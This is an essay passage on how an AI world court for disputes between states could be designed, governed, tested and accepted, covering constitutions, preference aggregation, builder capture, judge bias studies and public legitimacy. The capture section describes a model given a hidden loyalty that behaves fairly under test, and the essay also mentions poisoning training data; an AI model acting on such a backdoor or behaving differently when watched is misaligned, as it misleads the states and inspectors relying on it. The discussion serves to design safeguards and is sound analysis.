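Caputo sets out two theories of what a judge should do when explicit law doesn't settle a case. Ronald Dworkin wanted judges to look for principles that fit earlier decisions and make the law as a whole morally better. Cass Sunstein preferred analogies between cases and "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people accept a result without agreeing on the deeper reason for it. Sunstein's approach seems better suited to rival states, since A and B are more likely to agree that a particular merger was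 cheating than to agree on a theory of sovereignty. But he later accepted that judges need principles from outside the analogies to decide which similarities matter. For example, A might compare merging two models to splitting a payment to stay under a tax threshold, while B might compare it to two laboratories pooling their results, and the court would need such a principle to choose between them.

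### A constitution for the system

The builders could write those principles down. In Constitutional AI, a method from the American company Anthropic, engineers draft a list of principles in ordinary language, often telling an AI model to choose the more honest or more harmless response. The model uses the principles to compare possible answers, so people don't have to rate every one, and training then favours the answers that fit the principles better.

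States could negotiate a list like this for a court. It might include a rule that when a limit is ambiguous, the court should choose the reading that is harder to evade. That rule would probably decide the case for A, and B would have known about it before signing.

Most lines in the court's rules would be less decisive. Darmon and Reed (2026) note in *Courts for AI Constitutions* that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models runs to 80 pages and still leaves open what counts as "overwhelming" evidence or "extremely high" stakes. A longer text would only partly help. Caputo cites H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in a park. People learn what "vehicle" means in that rule from examples, and no text can cover every machine that somebody might later bring into the park.

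*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that AI researchers learn from the canons of interpretation, the standing rules lawyers use to read statutes, and notes that AI constitutions rarely draw on them. One familiar canon is that a specific provision overrides a general one. Canons would make an AI court more predictable, though they too can conflict.

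How closely a model follows its constitution is also uncertain. *C3AI* (2025) cites research in which a few general principles about the good of humanity made a model relatively harmless, while specific principles steered the finer details of behaviour, on which a court depends. But the paper also noted that nobody had investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. States would need that evidence about their own court before ratifying a constitution, because training could produce a court that doesn't follow the text they agreed to.

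### What humanity wants

The builders could ask people everywhere what they want and train the court on the answers, instead of relying on a text written by diplomats. Companies already do something like this on a small scale with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators choose the better of two responses, and a second model learns from their choices to give each response a single score. Training then pushes the main model towards responses with high scores.

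Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that where annotators really disagree, the method is a way of counting votes, though engineers usually treat the disagreement as noise. With unlimited comparisons, and if each answer's score can take any value, the method ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does. In this setting, that eighteenth-century voting rule scores each answer by how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. It favours compromises that few people strongly dislike, which may suit a court, but it doesn't always produce a winner.

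Suppose states ask the court to divide the water of a shared river. Three equal blocs disagree about which principle the court should put first: sovereignty (each state keeps the water that rises on its land), need (water goes where people lack it most) or efficiency (water goes where it produces most).

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Sovereignty | Need | Efficiency |
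| Y | Need | Efficiency | Sovereignty |
| Z | Efficiency | Sovereignty | Need |

Blocs X and Z prefer sovereignty to need, X and Y prefer need to efficiency, and Y and Z prefer efficiency to sovereignty. Every principle therefore loses to another by two blocs to one, a pattern called a Condorcet cycle. Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. If the court first compares need with efficiency and then compares the winner with sovereignty, sovereignty wins. If it starts with sovereignty and need, efficiency wins.

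The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, so all three principles tie on three points. In the formula that Halpern and colleagues give for the ideal result of training, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(β × score), where β sets how strongly the scores affect the result. Equal scores give every answer the same multiplier, so the probabilities don't change. Humanity's votes would therefore have no effect, and the court would still favour whichever principle its earlier training had favoured.

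A bloc could also win by drafting an extra principle. Suppose a bloc that favors sovereignty adds a fourth principle, "territorial integrity", that means almost the same thing, and every bloc ranks it just below sovereignty. With three, two, one and no points for the four places, sovereignty now gets six, efficiency five, need four and territorial integrity three. Sovereignty wins even though no bloc has changed its ranking of the original three principles. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates arise naturally in this kind of training, because language models produce many wordings of the same answer.

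*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single score can represent a group's majority preferences only if those preferences contain no cycle. It also proves that when people's rankings are partly random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible answers grows. This matters for a system that can phrase a ruling in thousands of ways, but it matters less for a choice between three principles. If three blocs ranked three principles at random, only one in 18 of the possible combinations (12 of 216) would produce a cycle. Real opinions about justice also aren't random. If Z merely swapped its second and third choices, need would beat both alternatives.

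The cycle proves that "apply what humanity wants" can be an incomplete instruction, even if everyone answers honestly and the system understands them perfectly. Somebody has to add a rule for breaking the deadlock. Humanity could still agree on some things despite the cycle. For example, all three blocs might forbid poisoning the river. The tie-breaking rule also need not be arbitrary, since states could choose it before they knew whose river the court would rule on.

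A newer training method, Nash learning from human feedback, does not reduce preferences to a single score. Liu and colleagues show that it produces a mixture of answers whenever no single answer beats all the others. In the river example, each principle would have a one-third chance of being applied. This is attractive in a chatbot asked for opinions, because it still sometimes gives minority views. But in a court, two states with identical claims could get opposite rulings by chance.

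### What people would want if they knew more

The three blocs may disagree because they know too little about rivers or about each other. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had "grown up farther together".

Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Giving him box B follows what Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition, rather than his decision. The system would model each person's mind and make much harder extrapolations of the same kind. It would then act where many people's extrapolated wishes agree. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, so this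 isn't a majority vote.

A later paper also titled *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Tarleton, 2010) presents CEV as an alternative to programming in a particular moral theory. CEV allows for the possibility that the programmers are wrong. Yudkowsky intended it as a starting procedure that would determine what procedure humanity wanted and could then replace itself, not as a final constitution. He also warned that parts of his essay were already obsolete.

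A court that used CEV as its standard might leave some cases undecided. When extrapolated wishes are too chaotic, the young system is supposed to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself, or shut down. That is sensible for a machine that might otherwise remake the world on a guess. But the river case would stay undecided if further knowledge didn't reconcile the three blocs. Yudkowsky remarks that the starting program would not mention whether Germany or France gets Alsace-Lorraine, but a court for territorial disputes eventually has to decide such questions.

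The losing side would also have trouble believing the ruling. B's government would hear that its citizens would have agreed with the court had they known more, and it would have no way to check. Yudkowsky doesn't think anyone should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests, but he thinks machines call for different precautions because human beings extrapolate badly and like to meddle. B might reply that human beings built this machine. Yudkowsky concedes that the programmers choose the starting point and that different starting points might lead to different final procedures.

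### The system's own moral judgment

The builders might instead train the system to reason well about morality and tell it to do what is right. One argument for this comes from Yudkowsky, who opposes giving AI a short list of commandments. He argues that human values have hundreds of components, so a machine that perfectly obeyed ten of them would violate the others, for example by keeping people safe at the cost of their liberty. Morality also changes, and a court fixed to the respectable opinions of 1800 would have protected slavery.

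He still didn't want to hand humanity's future to what he called an external god, though he kept that as an option in case CEV failed. States have more ordinary reasons to refuse. If the court may set aside the compute treaty whenever it finds the result unjust, A can't rely on the limit and B can't know what it has promised. The judgment would also be the system's own only in a limited sense, since it would come from text and feedback that the builders selected. B would be living under the builders' morality with no written version to consult.

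No design can exclude moral judgment entirely. Hart thought that courts must balance competing interests where rules and precedents don't settle a case, and a court with a treaty or constitution will still face such cases. But states can decide how much room to leave for that judgment. Under the compute treaty, the court should probably apply the treaty first, then the members' written instructions for interpreting it, and send any question still open back to the members. The treaty should also freeze use of the disputed model while they negotiate, because otherwise B would benefit whenever the text didn't address a question.

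### Giving the rules a public origin

A constitution could have better authors than a company's engineers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had members of the public write one for a chatbot. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants proposed rules and voted on each other's through Polis, an online deliberation platform. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation.

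The software sorted participants into two opinion groups. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group likely to agree by the share of the other, so that a large group couldn't outvote a small one. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, and removed duplicates by hand. The effective threshold was 0.723, so a statement that 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other supported would just miss it, with a score of 0.72. The researchers then trained one model on the resulting constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

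The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public's constitution put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The resulting models did equally well on mathematics and language tests, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. Its answers resembled American political opinion less, by two or three percentage points, probably because it more often declined to take a side. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution.

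The experiment is good evidence that a public can write usable rules for a chatbot. It is much weaker evidence about a world court, partly because all the participants were American. Its method of multiplying agreement across groups also becomes very demanding as groups are added. With ten groups, a statement that 95 per cent of each supported would score about 0.60 and fail. A more serious problem is that participants judged each statement separately. Blocs X, Y and Z might all approve of sovereignty, need and efficiency when judging them one at a time, and all three principles would enter the constitution. Huang and colleagues say that they left trade-offs between conflicting principles to the model. In a court, the AI would therefore have to break the voting cycle itself, without any public vote on how to do so.

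The legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes a more formal process in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024). He would educate the public, collect people's ideas openly, let a smaller group draft the constitution in private, and submit the draft to a referendum or an elected body. Unlike an AI world court, his "AI courts" would judge AI systems rather than be run by one. Anyone who thought a system had violated the constitution could sue, and developers would use the rulings to train later models. Governments could enforce the scheme with fines or by shielding compliant developers from liability.

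Case law would make vague principles more specific, but slowly. Abiri accepts that nobody can constantly retrain models already in use. If a review found that an AI world court had misread the term "single training run", the correction might appear only in the next version of the judge.

Abiri's idea of a public creates a larger difficulty, because a world court needs one constitution for everybody it judges. He thinks a constitution gets its authority from a particular political community that recognises itself as the author, and he expects different countries to write very different ones. He criticises companies for addressing "humanity", which is not an identifiable political community. The compute treaty might partly escape this objection, since its members share a purpose and each parliament could ratify a short constitution for that purpose. It is hard to see who could ratify a constitution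 for every dispute on earth.

Darmon and Reed would put a human court inside the AI company. Users would flag doubtful answers with a button, and AI would sort the complaints. For the hard cases, five to seven full-time staff would invite written arguments from the public, then publish a decision with their reasons. The company would use the rulings to train its next model and perhaps let current models consult them. Darmon and Reed think people give better input on particular cases than on abstract principles, which seems right, since it would be easier to ask the blocs about one river than about sovereignty in general.

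Darmon and Reed place the court inside the company partly because only insiders can change the model. They also blame the weakness of Meta's Oversight Board, which decided fewer than 250 cases in five years, on its position outside the company, its part-time members and its very narrow rulings. This is a reasonable trade-off for a chatbot, but in an AI world court it would make the builder's employees the final interpreters of the law between A and B. Darmon and Reed leave room for outside or elected members, and states would surely insist on them. But if those members decided what "single training run" meant, humans rather than the AI would be deciding the hardest part of the case.

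### Capture by the builder

Even an excellent constitution is of little use if one party controls the machine that applies it. Anyone who can alter a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, can alter the judge. If A had even an unaltered copy of the model, its lawyers could try thousands of versions of their argument in private and file the one that won. The operator of the hardware could delay a case, read confidential evidence or turn the court off. The Netherlands hosts the International Court of Justice, but that doesn't let it change how the judges think or test arguments on them in private.

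Few countries could build such a system. The leading models Caputo names (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) all come from American-owned companies, and their most obvious rivals are Chinese. The likely builders would therefore answer to governments that would often be parties to the largest disputes, or allies of the parties. The system could also favor some countries without anyone intending it, and researchers have already measured national bias in current models.

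A deliberate bias would be harder to find. Someone involved in training might give the system a hidden loyalty, so that it judged fairly in ordinary cases but favoured one state in a few important ones. If the loyalty affected one case in 10,000, inspectors who tested 1,000 cases at random would have less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. They could do better by testing the cases in which a state would gain most from a biased ruling, but a superintelligence might recognise the test and rule fairly. A good record in small disputes would reassure B very little about a ruling on its most important industry.

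Rival states could respond by building the court together. They would agree on the training data and instructions, watch the training and require several governments' consent for any change to the weights. Each could keep a digital fingerprint of the approved model and check that the court was running that version. These checks would catch a secret change made after approval but not a loyalty the model already had, so the states' inspectors would need access to the training from the beginning.

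Inspectors who can examine everything may learn how to build a superintelligence, or leave with a copy of one. Rivals do sometimes build dangerous or expensive things together. The United States, Russia and China are all members of ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, but an unfinished fusion reactor gives no member power over the others. Forethought's case for a multilateral AI project has the same problem as the court if the project's members distrust one another enough to need a court.

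Each state could instead build its own judge, and the states could require the judges to agree, much as each side in an arbitration often appoints one arbitrator. If state A's judge were secretly loyal to A, it could not win a case for A by itself, but it could still block a ruling against A. The states would therefore need a rule for deadlock. The judges might also share mistakes if they were trained on much the same text.

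The negotiators could use a test from Yudkowsky, who asks what advice he would give his worst enemies if they were programming a superintelligence and honestly wanted to avoid ruining the future, and then tries to follow it himself. Advice that names its author as the winner is worthless, because the enemy would put in his own name. A could apply the test to the compute treaty by writing the instructions it would want B's engineers to follow. It would probably ask for open training data, foreign inspectors and no private copies, and B could then ask A to accept the same terms.

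## How well AI systems judge today, and how people take their rulings

States considering an AI judge would compare it with the human judges they already have. The International Court of Justice has decided cases since 1946, and its judges have cast enough votes for researchers to test whether they favour their own countries.

### How far human judges favour their own countries

Eric Posner, who had argued with John Yoo for dependent tribunals, co-wrote the best-known test of judges' bias. *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (Posner and de Figueiredo, 2005) found strong evidence that judges favour the states that appoint them and states about as rich as their own. Judges voted for their home state about 90 per cent of the time, while other judges supported a given party about half the time. Evidence that they favour countries with a similar political system or culture was weaker.

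We can't determine from the votes who was right. A judge from B might back B out of loyalty, or because she understands B's legal arguments better than her colleagues do. A state that appoints a judge for a single case will also look for someone who already shares its view, so some of the pattern comes from the choice of judge.

A single loyal judge also makes less difference to the outcome than readers might expect from the 90 per cent figure. If the other 14 judges decided by tossing coins, they would split seven to seven about 21 per cent of the time, and only then would the home judge settle the case. A home judge who backed the home state 90 per cent of the time instead of 50 would raise that state's chance of winning from 50 to about 58 per cent. Real judges agree with each other much more often than they would by tossing coins, so the true effect is probably smaller. When both sides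 have a judge on the bench, the two biases roughly cancel out.

Loyalties that several judges share are more worrying because they move several votes at once. In *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, Ma and Guo again found, in cases from 2005 to 2016, that judges favour their home or appointing states, and also states that share a majority language with their own. In *Decision Making on the World Court*, Dyevre (2025) applied a statistical model to every divided vote up to January 2023, placing judges who often voted together close together on a scale. He then compared the judges with their home countries, using a similar scale that other researchers had built from UN General Assembly votes. Judges divided along the same lines as their countries, mainly for and against the West. Judges from more pro-Western states were less likely to favour an anti-Western state in court.

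Dyevre had to leave out unanimous votes, since they show no differences between judges, and this makes the Court look more divided than it is. Still, B's government could reasonably worry if most of the judges came from A's allies.

An AI world court with a single judge would have no other judges to dilute its bias. If the system ruled for A in 60 per cent of close cases, A would gain more than it would from the fiercely loyal judge in the coin-tossing example. Unless several AI systems sat together, the court would have to be much less biased than an individual human judge to be fairer than a panel of human judges.

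### Two experiments with an AI judge

The experiment closest to an AI world court was first run on human judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide a slightly altered version of a real appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal. They varied how sympathetic the defendant was and how well the lower court's decision fitted an earlier precedent. This produced four versions of the case, and each judge saw one.

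The share of judges who upheld the lower court's decision differed by about 45 percentage points between the two defendants, while the precedent had no detectable effect. The judges didn't mention the defendant's character in their written reasons. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, and compared its answers with those of 31 judges. The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant didn't. Law students had behaved the same way in the same experiment, while the judges had done the opposite. Posner and Saran changed their instructions to try to make the model act more like a judge, but this didn't work.

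Only about eight of the 31 judges decided each of the four versions, so one judge's change of mind would have moved the result for that version by 12 or 13 percentage points. Spamann and Klöhn had also deliberately made the precedent weak, and a good judge may have reasons for not following it. In a world court, where past judgments don't bind other states, GPT-4o's respect for precedent could even be a fault.

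In their next study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran tested a newer model, GPT-5, on a more ordinary case. Daniel Klerman and Spamann had asked 61 federal judges which American state's law should apply to a car accident. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French article, describes the design. Some judges had to apply Wyoming's firm rule, under which the law of the place of the accident governs. Others had to apply South Dakota's looser standard, under which the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute governs. Klerman and Spamann took the right answer under the South Dakota standard to be the state where both parties lived. They also varied where the accident happened and whether the plaintiff or the defendant seemed more sympathetic.

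Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech report on the study, gives the share of decisions that followed the law:

| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

A score near 50 per cent is no better than chance. It may mean that a model applied the same rule in both states, because always choosing the law of the place of the accident would be right in Wyoming and wrong in South Dakota.

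The judges' 52 per cent looks worse than it is because Klerman and Spamann counted any departure from their reading of the law as an error. A standard like South Dakota's gives judges some discretion, and some of them may have used it deliberately. Posner and Saran acknowledge this and don't call the judges careless. In this experiment, neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party. This may be because a car accident stirs less feeling than a war-crimes conviction, or because the earlier study, which had half as many judges, exaggerated the effect of sympathy.

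GPT-5's perfect score is limited evidence too. A system that makes no mistakes in 100 independent cases could still have a true error rate of about 3 per cent, and we learn less from 100 versions of one car accident than we would from 100 different disputes. More importantly, Posner and Saran could mark the answers because Klerman and Spamann had already decided what the law required. If A and B disagree about whether two merged runs count as a "single training run", there is no agreed answer to mark the ruling against.

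### Is strict rule-following a merit?

Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning a judge who applies the legal rules and ignores everything else. A realist judge, in their sense, also responds to fairness, sympathy and the likely consequences. They don't think progress in AI will settle which kind of judge is better. In the introduction to *Judge AI*, they write that the answer may depend more on questions about the nature of law that scholars have debated for centuries.

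Textualists, who want judges to apply the words of a law as written, have the clearest reason to welcome an AI judge. Kieffaber (2025) argues from a textualist view that strict rule-following is a merit. If legislators are supposed to make the exceptions, a judge who can't be persuaded to add more is doing the job properly. The argument is even stronger for disputes between states, because a state that signs the compute treaty consents to its words but may never have agreed to be bound by a judge's sense of fairness.

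Posner is more doubtful. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he noted that law students are rigid in the same way and asked whether his audience would want them as judges. The comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because we keep students off the bench for their lack of knowledge and experience. Strictness would be less of a worry in someone who always got the law right.

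The argument he makes with Saran about discretion is better. They regard human judges' apparent weakness as a strength, because a human judge can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result. Suppose B planned a training run of 0.98 × 10²⁷ operations, but a power cut wiped out part of the work and repeating it took the total to 1.01 × 10²⁷. A strict judge would find that B had broken the treaty and might order it to stop using the model, but a human judge might conclude that the drafters never meant to punish a power cut.

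The discretion that lets a judge forgive a power cut also lets a judge from a friendly country forgive B for merging two models, and Dyevre's results suggest that international judges don't use their discretion neutrally. But a strict court could go on enforcing a bad rule for years, because treaty members may need that long to agree on an amendment, while a parliament can repeal a harsh law within months.

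For a narrow treaty, strictness seems better on balance, provided that the members write in the exceptions they can foresee. For example, they could allow a 2 per cent margin for accidents, which would cover B's power cut. The case for some discretion is much stronger for a court that hears every kind of dispute between states, because it would meet too many situations that nobody had foreseen.

Strictness also does little to settle what unclear words mean. Some American judges have asked a language model. One federal appeals judge consulted a model on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, though the point didn't decide the case. Supporters hope that a model trained on large amounts of text can provide evidence of how people ordinarily use a word, which would leave less to the judge's choice. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*,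 reject the idea that this makes judging objective.

A speaker at an event described in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* gave a practical reason for doubt. She said that a model's answers depend on arbitrary design choices, and cited work by Google researchers on how cheaply outsiders can tamper with training data. Someone who spends as little as $60 on expired web domains, or edits Wikipedia in Slovak, might plant a false fact. If the meaning of "single training run" depended on what people wrote about it online, B would have an obvious reason to publish text supporting its own interpretation.

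### The same dispute in another language

GPT-5 was consistent in English about a car accident in the United States, but an AI world court would read pleadings and evidence in many languages, about matters on which countries disagree.

*This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) introduced BorderLines, a test with questions about roughly 250 disputed territories. The researchers asked several models who owned each territory, in the languages of the countries that claim it. They could ask about the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, for instance, in Chinese, Vietnamese and Tagalog and see whether the answer changed. The models showed substantial bias and often recalled different information in different languages. Larger models tended to do worse.

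These models predate GPT-4o, so their scores don't show how a current system would do. But the likely cause remains. People who write in Vietnamese and those who write in Chinese mostly learned different accounts of who owns the islands, and a model trained on text in both languages will absorb both accounts.

This could affect the compute treaty. The United Nations usually adopts its treaties in six languages, each equally authoritative, so the Chinese and English words for "single training run" would have the same legal force. If the court gave one answer in Chinese and another in English, the losing side would have a good reason to reject both. Translating everything into English first would make the answers agree, but the court might then take the English-language view of the dispute every time.

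*Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2025), a follow-up by Bryan Li and colleagues, suggests a better remedy. Models answered the same kind of question more consistently and with less bias when they first read Wikipedia articles in several languages than when they read articles only in the language of the question. Courts already do something similar when they insist on hearing both sides.

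Researchers have found national bias in newer models when testing judgment as well as knowledge. In the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025), Benjamin Jensen and colleagues gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 400 scenarios on topics such as military escalation and alliances. All seven treated some countries differently from others, often recommending less escalation and intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. It's hard to say whom this favours, since advice to hold back could keep a country out of a war or make it lose a dispute.

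Mikhail Salnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models a neutral description of a historical event and two national accounts of it, then asked which account was more accurate. The models favoured some countries' accounts, and telling them to be unbiased helped only a little. When the researchers put each account under the other country's name, the models sometimes changed their answer.

States could test an AI world court the same way, by swapping the names of A and B throughout the file and running the case again to see whether the ruling depended on the facts or the names. An AI judge has an advantage here, because a human judge would remember the first hearing. States could run the test before every judgment at little expense. It works badly when the facts identify the country, as they would in almost any border case. A very capable system might also recognise B from its chips and electricity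 grid.

### What these tests tell us about a superintelligence

Evidence about what current models can't do goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, scored 50 per cent on the car accident, and GPT-5, released that August, scored 100 per cent. Paar (2026) argues that AI systems fundamentally lack the abilities a judge needs, including the social skills to establish facts, the legal skills to assess them and the ability to justify a decision. That may describe many current systems, but a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at most of these things. Social skills also matter less in disputes between states, which argue largely through documents, although someone might have to question B's engineers.

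Evidence of bias may stay relevant longer, because greater ability doesn't necessarily remove bias. A model with more information about the Spratly Islands must still weigh old maps, recent occupation and treaties. If its training led it to favour one country when weighing them, a more capable version might keep the same bias and produce better arguments for it. The BorderLines result about larger models gives no reason to expect bias to disappear as systems grow.

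Good results are also hard to extrapolate to more capable systems. GPT-5's score shows that a machine can apply settled law without error in a case where people can check the answer. It is not evidence of how a machine would handle disputes in which only it could work out the answer, which are the main reason for wanting a superintelligent judge. Today's models also have little reason or ability to behave well just for a test, whereas a superintelligence might have both.

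The experiments are most useful as methods for testing a court. Changing an irrelevant fact, changing the language or swapping the parties' names should not change a fair ruling, whoever made it. States can check this without knowing the right answer, because they only need to see whether the rulings differ. A system that failed such tests would be unfit to judge, but one that passed could still be consistently wrong.

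### Where AI already helps to decide cases

Most courts that use AI keep it in the background. In his lecture, Posner mentioned surveys in which most American federal judges reported using AI tools in some way. He expects this background use to grow but doesn't expect AI to replace judges. Lawyers use the same tools, and courts have punished some for citing cases that an AI model had made up.

Private arbitration is moving faster because the parties can agree to nearly any procedure. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit that administers disputes, began offering an AI arbitrator for two-party construction cases argued only in writing. The system summarises the claims for the parties to check, then drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it.

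Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* reports that Bridget McCormack, who now champions an AI arbitrator, was previously chief justice of Michigan. In that job she reviewed complaints that lower judges had overlooked important evidence or failed to rule on part of a case. Feiner writes that an AI arbitrator would also make mistakes, but it wouldn't run short of time for its cases.

The step in which the parties confirm the summary would suit an AI world court. Before the ruling, while an objection could still change it, B could say that the court had misunderstood its two training runs. The human review would be much harder to copy. An experienced arbitrator can read a construction file and tell whether the draft ruling makes sense, but a superintelligence would be most valuable in cases where no human reviewer could judge the draft.

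In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a customer who had lost an arbitration against Valve, the company behind the Steam games shop, asked a federal court in California in April 2025 to cancel the award. He alleged that the arbitrator had handed the decision to ChatGPT without asking the parties. As indirect evidence, he said that the arbitrator had talked about using ChatGPT for other writing and that the award contained facts neither side had presented.

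Even if true, the allegation is more about consent than about the quality of AI. People who agree to an arbitrator agree to that person's judgment, and they can complain if somebody or something else supplies it. A and B would have no such complaint against an AI court they had both knowingly chosen, but they would if a human judge at the International Court of Justice secretly let a model write her opinion.

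China's courts use AI heavily but officially leave decisions to human judges. Chesterman (2022) opens with a judge in a Chinese court whose face and hairstyle were designed by computer scientists. In December 2022 China's Supreme People's Court told the country's courts to develop AI for a wide range of tasks, but ruled out letting it decide in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes. In 2024 a court in Shenzhen started using a large language model to help with cases from filing to drafting judgments. When a judge with a long queue of cases starts from the model's draft, the official rule may limit the AI's influence less than it appears to.

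Datzov (2024), in *AI Jurisprudence*, writes that courts around the world have adopted their first automated adjudicators. Some of the examples people cite are wrong. Since 2019, journalists have repeated that Estonia was building a robot judge for claims under €7,000, but the country's justice ministry denied this in 2022.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a virtual assistant with a woman's face, as the minister responsible for public procurement, the awarding of government contracts. He promised that this would make tenders free of corruption. The president's decree gave Rama responsibility for setting up the virtual minister, so a human politician remained legally in charge. In December 2025 a court put the director of the state agency that had developed Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated alleged tender-rigging. Whatever the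 outcome, the case supports Wiener's point that the people behind a machine matter as much as the machine, since an AI judge that can't take bribes gives little protection against corruption if the people who maintain it can be bribed.

### Who has the final word in law

International guidance currently says that a person should make the final decision. In December 2025, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published its *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals*, which advise courts to use AI to assist human judges, not replace them. The guidelines are not binding, but they record what many specialists and governments consider acceptable.

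The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, treats an AI system as high-risk if a court uses it to research facts and law or to apply the law to facts, or if it is used in a similar way in private dispute resolution with legal effects for the parties. The makers of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it and override its output. The preamble adds that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". This is not an outright ban on AI judges, because a preamble guides how courts read a law but doesn't create a duty by itself.

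These texts were written with courts for people and companies in mind. States could still create an AI world court by treaty, because UNESCO's advice isn't binding. But European governments would have to justify letting a machine decide a border dispute after insisting that a person make the final decision in a case about an unpaid bill.

They could avoid the difficulty by having a human judge sign each ruling, which would be a real safeguard if she could check the reasoning. Otherwise she would be in the same position as the foreign minister who dares not reject an advisory opinion, and the ruling would count as a human decision under the treaty even though no human had really made it. Posner has another reason for keeping people involved when a case is so close that either result would be defensible: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

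### Whether people think an AI judge is fair

Perceived legitimacy is easier to measure than legitimacy, and people are less hostile to AI judges than one might expect. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked people to rate the fairness of legal proceedings they read about. In some versions a human decided the case, and in others an AI system did. They also varied whether the person concerned got a hearing and whether people could understand how the judge had reached the decision.

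People rated the human judge as fairer than the AI judge, a difference the researchers call the human-AI fairness gap. A hearing and an understandable decision each made the AI judge seem fairer. An AI judge with both seemed about as fair as a human judge with neither, though a human judge with both would still seem fairer than the AI.

The gap came mainly from doubts about whether the AI would reach an accurate result and consider the case thoroughly, rather than from a wish for a judge who can understand what people are going through. A superintelligence with a good public record might remove those doubts and so close much of the gap.

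This is hard to apply to a world court because the participants were rating short descriptions of strangers' cases, and none of them had just lost anything. When a court orders B's government to shut down its best AI model, B's citizens will have lost something themselves, and they will probably hear about the ruling from politicians who want them to reject it.

In 2021 researchers at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about cutting the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI system with access to their data. Among Europeans, 51 per cent were in favour. Support was 66 per cent in Spain and 75 per cent in China, but 69 per cent of British respondents and 60 per cent of Americans opposed the idea.

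The wording matters a great deal because the question combined having more AI with having fewer politicians, which gave people who disliked parliament a reason to say yes. The survey also took place before ChatGPT, when few people had talked to a capable AI system. And the question wasn't about judges, whom people in many countries trust more than politicians, so those who would accept an AI in place of a member of parliament might not accept one in place of a judge.

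Nicole Gillespie and colleagues asked about trust in AI directly in a larger and more recent survey, *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 46 per cent were willing to trust AI systems, with 57 per cent willing in emerging economies and 39 per cent in advanced ones. If the same pattern held for an AI world court, the people most willing to accept it would mostly live in countries that couldn't build it. But people who trust an AI system to answer a question or plan a journey may not trust one built by an American or Chinese company when it rules against their government.

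### An AI that mediates

People may find it easier to accept AI that helps them agree than AI that decides for them. The best evidence comes from Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, describes the system, which is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who hoped that free and equal discussion could lead people to agreement.

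Small groups of people in Britain considered divisive questions about public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person first wrote an opinion in private. A language model read all the opinions and drafted several statements that the group might endorse. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to pick a winner. Members then criticised the chosen statement, and the system used their criticisms to revise it.

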